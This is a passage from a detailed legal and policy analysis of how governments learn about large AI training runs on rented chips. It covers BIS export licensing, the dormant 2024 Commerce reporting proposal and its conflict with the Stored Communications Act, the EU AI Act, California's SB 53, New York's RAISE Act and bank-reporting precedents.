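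If the example customer had a Chinese parent and rented chips in Ireland, it would therefore need a provider with a licence. Splitting the order among four data centres would not change this, because each would still supply 5,000 chips, more than six times the threshold. To avoid the requirement, the customer would have to use at least 27 data centres, none linked to another, and it could hardly train one large model across them.

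TPP measures how fast the chips could run, not how much computing the customer has done. A cluster exactly at the threshold could perform 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second, or 3 × 10^17 at 40% utilisation. At the lower rate, it would take more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations that SB 1047 used to define a covered model. The export threshold therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. At $5 per chip-hour, the 758 H100s needed to roughly reach the threshold cost about $2.7 million a month.

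#### Which data centres to add together

The 12,000,000 TPP can come from one data centre or from several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, which could describe much of an ordinary public cloud. A provider with 300 H100s serving Chinese companies in each of three linked data centres would have 900 and need a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to covered companies from the rest.

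It is less clear whether a provider must add different customers together. BIS refers to computing for "an entity", which suggests counting each company separately, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would be below the threshold if counted separately and above it if counted together. A cautious provider would count them together until BIS clarifies the point.

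### What reaches the government

#### Due diligence

BIS requires "robust due diligence" from data centres and chip exporters. They must find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. This duty goes further than the licence requirement. A Chinese fund with a 10% stake in a French developer would not make the developer's ultimate parent Chinese, but the provider should still find out about the stake and record why no licence was needed.

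Providers normally keep the results of customer checks in their own files. A provider that checks a customer, finds that its parent company is American and rents out the chips does not have to send BIS the file merely because it made the check. Export rules generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years, compared with ten under sanctions rules.

If BIS later wants the file, the SCA limits how the agency can get it from a provider the Act covers. A subpoena probably would not cover ownership papers or chip numbers, the two items that matter most under section 744.24, so investigators would need a court order for them. They could also ask the customer, or subpoena the company that sold the provider its chips, because the SCA does not protect the seller's own sales records.

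#### The licence application

An application gives BIS information about the customer before the service starts. On its standard form, BIS asks who will receive and use the items, how many there are, what they are worth and what they are for. An honest application for the example customer would have to include the Chinese parent, the 20,000 chips and the planned training run. Other government agencies also review applications.

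The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China and Macau, which is separate from section 744.24, gives an idea of how much BIS may demand. It allows BIS to consider licences for the H200 and less advanced chips case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse. In return, the applicant must give BIS:

- a list of intended remote users that are in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran
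- a description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures
- a description of its physical security.

If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify that it will not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. This restriction lasts long after the rental ends. BIS estimates that its standard application takes 29.7 minutes to submit, which probably does not include the time needed to trace a customer's owners.

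#### Reports on chips sent to five countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them.

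If an American provider equips a data centre in Malaysia, the server maker that ships the chips would normally have to file an event-triggered report on where the hardware is going. The report is about the provider, whose own customers may not have signed up yet.

### Licence applications and the SCA

A provider that names an existing customer in a licence application gives a government agency a customer record. Nobody has subpoenaed the record, so the SCA's exception for legal process does not apply and the provider needs the customer's consent.

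The provider can usually expect the customer to consent to disclosure, since the customer needs the licence to get the chips. If the customer refuses, the provider can decline to apply for the licence and end the service. As with rejected orders under sanctions rules, the Stored Communications Act (SCA) may not protect a company that has not yet become a customer.

Sometimes the company that sells the chips will apply instead. The provider may give customer records to the seller, but it would know that the seller was going to pass them to BIS. This raises the same doubt as selling records to a data broker that supplies an agency. The customer's written consent would remove the doubt. Many foreign data-centre operators will not have this problem, because they do too little business in the United States for the SCA to bind them.

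### Is disclosure still a choice if no licence means no service?

In principle, a licence application differs from a reporting duty because the provider starts the process. It wants to do something the law otherwise prohibits, so it gives BIS the information needed to decide. A provider that turns the customer away does not have to apply, and export rules do not generally require it to report the lost order, though OFAC's rules on rejected transactions might. Under a threshold reporting duty, the training run can go ahead, but the provider must tell the government about it even if it wants nothing from the government.

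That difference matters to the provider, which can refuse one customer and rent the chips to someone else. It matters much less to a developer with a Chinese parent company. Changing to a Malaysian or Irish provider would not help, because the control applies to the chips, whoever the provider is. The developer could use Chinese chips, stay below the threshold or look for a data centre in the United States. If none of these is practical, it must either let BIS learn about its project or abandon it. For that developer, the licence requirement works like a reporting duty, but is more intrusive because BIS can also refuse the licence.

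BIS still learns nothing from licence applications about a French or American developer with the same 20,000 chips. As long as most developers do not need a licence, BIS cannot rely on applications to find out who is training large models. It also learns only about customers for whom a provider thought it worthwhile to apply.

The difference would shrink if nearly everyone needed a licence. The United States came close to this in the last days of the Biden administration, when BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence worldwide for advanced chips, with exceptions that favoured American cloud companies and certain allies. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) compares it to the Allied Powers' rationing in the First World War.

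Even some shipments to allies would have required paperwork. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the recipient in certain transactions had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside a list of approved countries, including by renting out access to them. If the shipment exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, or about 15,980 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first export. BIS could therefore have had to receive one for the example's shipment of 20,000 chips to France, even if nobody suspected the buyer of anything. This was in substance a threshold report, based on the size of a shipment rather than of a training run.

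BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Older compliance guides may still describe the rescinded rule's certifications and controls on model weights as current law.

### The case for the rule, and the objections

BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models that help develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. It calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones, because selling the same chips to the same companies already required a licence. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed "dangerous export control loopholes".

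The existing controls are not entirely consistent. BIS will review applications to rent chips to a Chinese company case by case. Under the January rule, it would also review applications to ship H100s to that company in China case by case, but it would presumptively deny applications to sell them to the company's Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary therefore has a better chance of renting the chips than of owning them, which is defensible because BIS can have a rental stopped. It is harder to explain why the company should have a better chance of owning them in China, where American officials have the least control, than in Ireland.

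Heim and Egan advised BIS in 2023 against restricting whole countries' access to large amounts of rented computing. They recommended checking the identity of all large customers and refusing only companies of concern, such as those on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations. They warned that a blanket ban would take business from American providers, encourage China to build its own industry and push customers towards less regulated countries, where the United States could no longer see what they were doing.

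The 2026 rule partly addresses the point about less regulated countries, because a foreign data centre with American chips needs a licence too. BIS also threatens measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. But the rule does not cover clusters of Chinese chips, so if a Chinese developer moved to one, BIS would not see its name or its chip-hours. How much this matters depends on how many licences BIS grants. If it refuses nearly all applications, the case-by-case policy will work much like the ban that Heim and Egan opposed.

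Heim and Egan left room for a broader restriction, but argued that the models of 2023 had not yet shown national security risks serious enough to justify one. They added that the government could cut off access quickly if later models did. BIS now says models can pose such risks, so the disagreement is partly about timing. The case for a broad rule is stronger for today's models than it was for those of 2023.

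They also suggested that Commerce collect figures from American providers every six months on how much computing each region was using. Regional totals would show a sudden rise in Chinese demand without identifying individual customers, provided that each region had enough of them.

Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as key issues for industry to raise before comments close on 19 January 2027. The firm also considers BIS's claims about the legal status of some earlier deployments "contestable". If a provider was already serving a Chinese company and BIS thinks the arrangement was unlawful, an application to continue it could give the agency evidence against the provider. Providers in this position need legal advice before they apply, and the February deadline leaves little time to get it.

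China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. A companion bill from Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, was in the Senate Banking Committee in March, and neither version appears to have become law by December.

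The House bill covers a foreign person who remotely uses an item under US export jurisdiction over a network, if the Commerce Secretary decides that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Everything located in the United States is under that jurisdiction, so the bill would let BIS require a licence for remote use of the data centre in Ohio, which section 744.24 does not seem to cover.

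McCormick has argued that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access. A company challenging the November rule could quote this. BIS would reply that it is regulating exports and transfers of chips, which Congress has already authorised it to do. That reply is strongest when a company ships new chips to a data centre, and weakest when a data centre rents chips it has already installed to a new customer.

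The bill does not set a threshold or list the customers who would need a licence. Latham & Watkins points out that BIS would have to write those rules, and that the bill's wording is broad enough to cover much more than AI chips. How much customer information providers had to disclose would depend on how widely BIS used the power. Requiring licences for Chinese companies renting in the United States would add a small group of customers to those BIS already hears about, while requiring them for every foreign company renting more than 758 H100s would give BIS the names of many developers not suspected of wrongdoing.

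## Laws and proposals that require large training runs to be reported

BIS learns through export licensing only about customers who need a licence. A government that wants to know about every large training run must require either the compute provider or the developer to report it. The choice matters in the United States because the Stored Communications Act (SCA) limits what a provider may tell an agency about a customer, but not what a developer may tell the agency about its own work.

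In January 2024, the US government proposed requiring compute providers to report large training runs, but it never adopted the proposal. It required developers to report them for about a year, until President Trump revoked the order behind the requirement. The main remaining duties, in the European Union, California and New York, fall on developers.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was meant to carry out executive orders from two presidents. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. It concerned hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can serve legal process. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the department to make infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers report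 any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most sanctions.

The 2021 order led to the proposed identity checks. Each provider would have needed a written programme for collecting every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreign individual who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. It would also have had to keep these records for two years after the account closed or was last used. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, wanted a maximum of 90 days.

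The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) estimated that the checks would cost $2.5 billion a year. It applied the share of revenue that American banks spent on know-your-customer work in 2019, about 5.2%, to the $48.6 billion IaaS industry. This is a rough guess because cloud companies might spend a very different share.

A provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse could have escaped the identity checks. It would still have had to report training runs.

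#### Who would have reported, and when

The reporting duty covered any American person or company that offered IaaS, including American resellers. The Department of Commerce (2024) defined IaaS broadly enough to include bare-metal servers and free trials, but excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers from the duty. A French developer who contracted with a provider's Irish subsidiary might therefore have gone unreported, unless the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller.

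A provider had to report a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that resulted, or "could result", in someone training a large AI model with "potential capabilities that could be used" for cyberattacks. The words "on behalf of" would have covered a French developer that rented through a Delaware company. The duty applied only if the provider knew about the transaction, but knowledge included having reason to believe that it existed or being aware that it was highly probable.

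Commerce gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign one, partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will train such a model with them.
- An American company agrees to train a small model for a foreign client, but the job changes and the model comes to qualify.
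- An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building. The company doing the training reports, and the landlord does not.

#### What the report would have contained

| Subject | Information required |
|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, country of incorporation, ultimate owners, and where the training request came from |
| Payment | Card or account number, transaction identifier, or cryptocurrency wallet |
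| Contact and access | Email address, telephone number, and the IP address, date and time of each login or administrative action |
| Training run | Estimated number of operations, expected start and finish dates, and training practices, apparently including the type of chip |
| Security | How the developer stores and protects its weights, and any incident in the past four years that exposed its weights or source code |

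The proposal would have required providers to report an estimate of the number of operations. Like California's SB 1047, it did not require them to report the number of chips or the hours of use, which are hard for a customer to falsify. A provider would have had to calculate the estimate from the chips and hours or rely on the customer's figure.

The provider would have had 15 calendar days to file. If it knowingly signed a reportable contract on 1 March, its report would have been due on 16 March. A foreign reseller would have had the same 15 days to report to the American provider, which would then have had until 31 March to pass the report to Commerce. Commerce could have asked follow-up questions, with another 15 days for the answers. If a reseller failed to report and did not correct this, the provider would have had to suspend the reseller's service.

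The maximum civil penalty was the usual one under IEEPA, or $432 million for the $216 million rental in the worked example.

#### A threshold without a number

The proposal did not specify what size of training run had to be reported. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules. Until it did, a training run met the test in Order 14110 if it took more than 10^26 operations and the developer ran it on a single-site cluster with fast links and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

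Suppose the customer with 20,000 H100s is French. Its run, at about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, is probably below the first limit. Its cluster is certainly below the second limit, which is the same speed that SB 1047 used. The provider would therefore have had nothing to report under the interim test unless the chips were part of a much larger cluster.

Commerce could have set a lower limit afterwards without asking for public comment on the number. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that this would be unlawful. An agency may skip public comment when it interprets an existing rule, but the interpretation has to follow from the rule's wording. The phrase "potential capabilities that could be used" in cyberattacks does not imply any particular number of operations. One of the cases the coalition cites, *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), is similar. The Agriculture Department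 had required sturdy enclosures for dangerous animals and then "interpreted" this to mean a fence eight feet high. A federal appeals court held that the department could not impose the eight-foot requirement without public comment.

Commerce could easily have fixed this by putting 10^26 in the rule itself, as BSA suggested, and inviting comments whenever it wanted to change the figure.

### Could providers have filled in the form?

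According to SIIA, a provider normally knows only how much computing a customer uses and on what kind of infrastructure. That slightly understates what providers know, since many can also tell training from inference. But they have no record of a developer's past security breaches, or of how it protects its model weights on other companies' machines. Providers would have had to ask customers for this information, and customers would have had good reason not to give it. SIIA also expected that existing contracts would have to be renegotiated, because they did not provide for such questions.

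The trade groups also objected to the words "could result". Almost any purchase of computing could eventually contribute to a large model, so a cautious provider might have questioned nearly every foreign customer. SIIA wanted the duty to cover only usage that actually resulted in training a large model, and to exclude fine-tuning. Limiting the duty to actual training would remove much of the uncertainty, but might delay reports until a run was well under way.

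The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) thought the definition might cover almost every generative model. Commerce's list of malicious activities included disinformation, which any model that writes text or makes pictures can produce. Only a model that met the technical conditions counted, so the definition's reach would also have depended on those conditions. Lu warns that a test based on what a model can do, rather than how much computing it used, might push providers to inspect training data and other content that they promise not to look at.

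A threshold of a fixed number of operations avoids most of these problems. BSA conceded that it would still cover some harmless work, because providers can't always tell what a large cluster is doing. It would also miss smaller but powerful models, BSA said. BSA rightly considered the threshold more objective than the alternative, though a provider would still have to estimate how many operations a training run uses.

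In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), eleven associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and trade groups from Germany and Japan, asked Commerce to consider limiting the reports to countries of concern. This would have spared French developers and placated their government. But Commerce would then have learned nothing about large training runs in most of the world, and it might have banned rentals to the remaining countries instead of requiring reports, as it has since partly done.

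### The Stored Communications Act objection

The most serious legal objection was that providers could not file the reports without breaking the SCA. Salgado and Litt made the argument in April 2024, and CDT, SIIA and others made it in their comments to Commerce. It has four steps:

1. IaaS providers are remote computing services under the SCA.
2. The SCA forbids a remote computing service to give customer records to a government agency without legal process, unless an exception applies.
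3. The reports would consist of customer records, and no exception applies.
4. Neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute.

If all four are correct, the proposal would have ordered providers to do something that Congress had prohibited. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human-rights groups, complained in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that Commerce had not explained how to reconcile the proposal with the prohibition. Salgado and Litt had found no mention of the problem in the proposal.

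#### Are all IaaS providers covered?

The first step is right for public clouds, but probably not for every company in the proposal. In Commerce's third and fourth examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client and hands over the result. That company may be selling a finished product rather than a processing service. If so, the SCA would not protect its client. The SCA may also not cover a data centre built for a single tenant.

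CDT suggested that Commerce could keep the reporting duty but limit it to companies the SCA doesn't cover. This would have exempted most of the industry, but it might still have produced reports on some of the largest training runs, since developers often train their biggest models at sites built for them. Customers could have avoided the duty by moving to a public cloud, but few public clouds could offer a developer 100,000 linked chips at short notice.

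#### Would the reports contain protected records?

SIIA points out that a name, address, telephone number and means of payment are basic subscriber information, which an agency can get with a subpoena. CDT thinks the IP address logs might need a court order. A log that ties an address to each administrative action does contain more than the login times and temporary addresses that the SCA lets an agency get with a subpoena. Commerce would also need a court order for the size and dates of the run, the most useful part of the report, and it could not get one without a criminal investigation.

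Information about security practices is different because the provider has no record of it and would have had to get it from the customer. A customer that filled in a questionnaire marked "for submission to the Department of Commerce" would find it hard to deny that it had consented to the submission.

The same idea might have made the rest of the report lawful. CDT is right that the consent exception did not apply to the proposal as written, because providers had to report whether or not the customer agreed. Commerce did want providers to notify customers about the disclosure of identifying information, but a customer who has been notified has not necessarily agreed. Commerce could instead have prohibited providers from renting more than a set amount of computing to any foreign customer that had not consented to a report. Customers might have argued that such consent was not real, but their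 argument would have been weaker if they could refuse and still rent smaller amounts.

Reports from foreign resellers would have raised fewer difficulties. Many of them are beyond the reach of the SCA. The American provider would still have been passing on information about the reseller, its own customer, but a reseller that sends in a report for forwarding to Commerce has plainly agreed to the disclosure.

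#### Does IEEPA override the SCA?

The fourth step is true but incomplete, because IEEPA itself lets the president demand information from "any person". The conflict is therefore between two statutes, as it is with sanctions reports. Salgado and Litt answer that a general law from the 1970s does not override a later, more specific one. The 2001 amendments to both Acts weaken their point about dates. Their point about specificity is stronger here than for sanctions, because IEEPA does not mention training runs.

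The Supreme Court has since interpreted IEEPA narrowly. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it held 6–3 that the president's power under the Act to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, and the majority declined to infer so large a power from the word "regulate".

The ruling does not undermine reporting duties themselves, because IEEPA explicitly mentions reports. Commerce could even cite the ruling, since a Court that takes the text seriously should give effect to the words "any person". But Commerce also needs IEEPA to override the SCA, a privacy statute that IEEPA never mentions, and IEEPA has no clause that makes it apply despite other laws. Judges who would not read "regulate" to include tariffs seem unlikely to read "any person" as creating an unwritten exception to the SCA. This is an inference from a case about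 a different power, though, and a court might read IEEPA more broadly where the president asks only for information.

On balance, the objection succeeds against the proposal as written, at least for public clouds. Unlike sanctions reports, the training-run reports would have covered customers whose activity was legal.

#### Ways around the conflict

Congress could end the dispute by adding an exception to the Stored Communications Act for reports of training runs above a stated size. The exception would need to cover the size and dates of the run as well as the customer's name.

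BSA proposed putting the duty on customers instead, which would not need a change to the SCA. Commerce has little power over a developer in Paris, but it could forbid providers to start a large job for a foreign customer until the customer showed a receipt for its own report. The provider would then give the government no customer information, and a customer that refused to report could not use the provider's chips for the job. IEEPA is a better basis for this kind of rule, because the Act is mainly for restricting transactions with foreigners.

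#### Two weaker objections

SIIA also argued that logging customers' IP addresses would amount to using a "pen register", a device that records whom someone communicates with. Using one without a court order is generally illegal. This argument seems less persuasive, because the pen-register law has exceptions for providers that record such information to run and protect their services, and providers already log administrators' connections for those reasons. It would be stronger if a provider had to start collecting logs it had no use for.

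The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the proposal went beyond IEEPA, because the Act covers only transactions with a foreign interest and exempts the exchange of information across borders. The first point is a good objection to the identity checks, since providers would have had to collect details from Americans to find the foreign customers. It hardly affects the training-run reports, which concerned foreign customers by definition. The coalition applied the second point mainly to services such as proxies, which exist to carry information, rather than to chips rented for training.

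### What happened to the proposal

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Order 14110. Lu notes that Trump's administration planned to assess which parts of it to keep. The revocation removed the instruction to require training-run reports and checks by foreign resellers. It did not affect Order 13984, which Trump himself had issued, so the instruction to make American providers verify their foreign customers stayed in place.

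Commerce does not seem to have issued a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce also publishes a list of its planned rules twice a year. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised a 2025 list that included a planned rule on cloud computing, but it covered services supplied by companies controlled by foreign adversaries, not foreign customers of American clouds. The firm's summary of a 2026 list mentions a long-term plan for a rule on "certain transactions involving data centers", a description too vague to identify the rule.

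The 2024 proposal appears in neither summary, even among the withdrawn rules. The firm selects rules that affect international trade, so the omission is weak evidence that Commerce has abandoned the proposal. The proposal is best described as dormant. It never bound anyone, so a provider that reported a customer because of it could not have cited a legal duty to do so.

Commerce could still finish the identity-check rules under Executive Order 13984. That order covers verifying customers, keeping records and restricting accounts, so Commerce would probably need a new instruction from the president to revive the training-run reports.

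The November export rule, the federal government's main step on rented computing in 2026, requires licences. The reports that Morrison Foerster describes concern chip shipments rather than training runs.

### Order 14110's duty on developers

Order 14110 also made developers report on themselves, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defence. A company had to report if it was developing, or intended to develop, a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model. Until Commerce set its own test, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The company had to describe its planned training, its measures for protecting the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests.

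A second duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. This duty could cover a compute provider, but the provider would have reported its own machines and would not have had to name a customer, so the SCA was not an obstacle.

In September 2024 BIS proposed to make these duties permanent. American companies would have notified BIS every quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The draft also covered large clusters and required their speed to be measured without sparsity, so companies would not have had to use the doubled figures in chip advertisements. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

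The draft lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order four months later, and it never became final. An American developer with the example's 20,000 chips would not have had to report under either the order or the draft, because its run was about 62% of the limit for runs and its cluster about 20% of the limit for clusters.

### The European Union's notice at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Article 52 requires the model's developer, which the Act calls the "provider", to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. The Act does not require the company that rents out the chips to notify the Commission.

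The example customer's run is about six times the limit. At 8 × 10^18 operations per second, it would pass 10^25 operations after about 14.5 days, having used roughly $35 million of computing. But the deadline would normally come sooner, because a developer that has rented 20,000 chips for 90 days knows roughly how much training it will do. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission also expects the developer to estimate this before a large run starts.

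If the customer trained several models, the total for the rental does not show whether any of them exceeded the limit, because only the customer knows how many there were. Six equal models would each use about 1.03 × 10^25 operations, just over the limit, while seven would each fall below it.

The duty to notify the Commission applies to developers that offer their models in the EU, even if they train them in the United States. A developer that trains its model in Ireland but never offers it in the EU generally need not notify. In its notice, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

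The Commission has no routine way to detect a run that a developer conceals. The compute provider's billing records would be useful evidence, but the Act does not require the provider to send them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It omits the earlier bill's duties for operators of computing clusters and does not require anyone to tell the state that a training run has started.

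SB 53 requires developers to publish information about a new model when they release it, and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and regularly send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries may reveal that a company has a powerful unreleased model, but they need not give the size or dates of its training.

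New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also give a new office in the state's financial regulator a statement identifying the company and its owners, so New York will have a register of large developers but not of their training runs.

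The example customer is below the limit in both states. If it later trained the same model with another 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the total would reach 10^26, because both laws count later training.

| Measure | Who reports | Size limit | Status in December 2026 | Report on the 20,000-chip run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Provider, about foreign customers | Left open, with an interim limit of 10^26 operations on a very large cluster | Never adopted | No, under the interim limit |
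| Order 14110 | Developer | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 | No |
| BIS draft, September 2024 | Developer | 10^26 operations | Never adopted | No |
| EU AI Act | Developer | 10^25 operations | In force | Yes, if it trains one model and offers it in the EU |
| SB 53 | Developer | 10^26 operations | In force | No |
| RAISE Act | Developer | 10^26 operations | Starts January 2027 | No |

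## How threshold reporting differs in principle from answering a legal demand

A court order and a threshold report could give an agency the same facts about the customer in the worked example, including its name, how many chips it has (20,000) and for how long (90 days). Before issuing the order, a judge would have to find that this customer's records matter to a criminal investigation. The report needs no such finding, because lawmakers have already decided they want to know about every customer of that size. An event-triggered report falls between the two. The provider files it without being asked, but only about a particular customer identified under a legal rule or through the provider's own suspicion.

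### Six points of comparison

| | Disclosure on demand | Event-triggered report | Threshold report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | An official asks about a customer | The provider does or discovers something, such as blocking a sanctioned customer's property | An activity passes a set size |
| Does anyone need to suspect the customer? | Usually. A warrant needs probable cause and a court order needs specific facts, but a subpoena needs only relevance | Officials don't, but the customer must match a rule or look suspicious to the provider | No |
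| Who checks the demand? | A judge, either beforehand or when someone objects | The provider applies the rule itself | Nobody checks each report. Lawmakers and courts check the rule |
| How many innocent customers does it expose? | Usually few, but a reverse search can expose many | Those the provider misidentifies or wrongly suspects | Nearly everyone it covers |
| Can the customer contest it? | Yes, if it finds out in time | Usually only afterwards | It can challenge the rule, but hardly a report that gives its size correctly |
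| What may the government do with the data? | Mainly pursue the investigation that justified the demand | Enforce the rule, and share the report as the law allows | Whatever the reporting law allows, which may include searching the data for years |

A threshold report can expose fewer innocent companies than a legal demand. BIS expected its 2024 draft rule for developers to affect no more than 15 companies, while a reverse search for everyone who rented 1,000 chips last month could easily return more.

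A fixed threshold also gives officials less freedom to single someone out. An investigator chooses whom to subpoena, and the target may never learn why. A rule that covers every training run above 10^26 operations applies equally to the government's friends and critics, and anyone can read it and object before it takes effect. But they have to object before they know whose data the government will hold or what it will want to do with it. No one reviews a threshold report the way a judge can review a warrant application, by asking why the police want a particular company's files, so the law itself has to limit how officials use the reports.

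### Two kinds of bank report

American banks have long filed both kinds of unprompted report, threshold and event-triggered. A bank must file a threshold report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, for cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Suspicious-activity reports are event-triggered and rest on the bank's judgement. According to an earlier GAO review, a bank must generally file one when it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more.

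A $12,000 cash deposit from selling a car triggers a cash report, even if the sale was entirely innocent. Three cash deposits of $9,500 on consecutive days don't, but the bank may suspect that the customer is avoiding the threshold and report that suspicion instead.

The cash reports come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which separated record-keeping from reporting. Banks had to keep many records that officials could obtain only through existing legal process. The Act also let the Treasury require banks to report large transactions without waiting for a request.

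#### *California Bankers v. Shultz*

A bank, a bankers' association, the ACLU and several depositors challenged both duties. A lower court upheld the recordkeeping duty but struck down the duty to report domestic transactions, because the Act was broad enough to let the Treasury demand the details of almost any transaction. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court reversed the ruling on domestic reports by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, judged the reports that the Treasury had actually required, not the most intrusive ones it could have required.

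The majority rejected the banks' Fourth Amendment argument for reasons that mostly carry over to compute. The reports covered abnormally large transactions that the bank had taken part in. The bank already had much of the information, and anything else it had to ask the customer for was limited and clearly described. A report giving the customer's name, the chips and the dates of a very large rental would fit. A report on the developer's past security breaches would fit less well, because the provider had no part in them.

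The banks also complained that the recordkeeping duty made them spy on their customers for the government. The Court answered that they were not "conscripted neutrals", because they were parties to the payments and had a stake in them. A compute provider that earns $216 million from a rental is also a party with a stake in the transaction.

*Shultz* did not decide whether customers could object to the reports. The Court held that the depositors had no standing to challenge the domestic reports because none of them had claimed to have made a cash transaction above $10,000. The Court later largely resolved the question in its 1976 bank-records ruling, *United States v. Miller*, which *Chatrie* left in place.

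There would have been no majority without the votes of Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, who were uneasy about going further. Powell wrote that a significant extension of the reports would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions", because financial transactions reveal people's activities, associations and beliefs, and officials could read the reports without going to a judge. Justice William Douglas warned in dissent that the government would also find reports from bookshops, hardware stores and drugstores very useful.

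Powell's worry is a weak objection to reporting on a dozen large AI developers but a much stronger one to reporting on everyone who rents a few chips, because some of those customers will be individuals running private projects.

The Court was also considering reports that Congress had expressly authorised, and it did not have to reconcile them with a privacy statute like the SCA. *Shultz* therefore supports the constitutionality of a reporting law, but it does not permit a report that the SCA forbids.

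#### What the government does with the reports

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal in that period. This figure understates their use because some agencies also download the data into their own systems. But even counting both routes, GAO found that in 2023 agencies looked at less than 3% of the decade's reports.

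The system looks better when judged by the share of investigations that use its reports. RegReport's *In ’23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money-laundering reports linked to 15%* (2024) cites FinCEN's figure that about 15.4% of active FBI investigations in fiscal 2023 were linked to bank reports. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the federal tax agency, say they use such reports in nearly all their investigations, and that cases using them had a 98% conviction rate over three years. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthony (2026) concludes that the Bank Secrecy Act doesn't work and accuses FinCEN of unlawfully withholding data needed to evaluate it.

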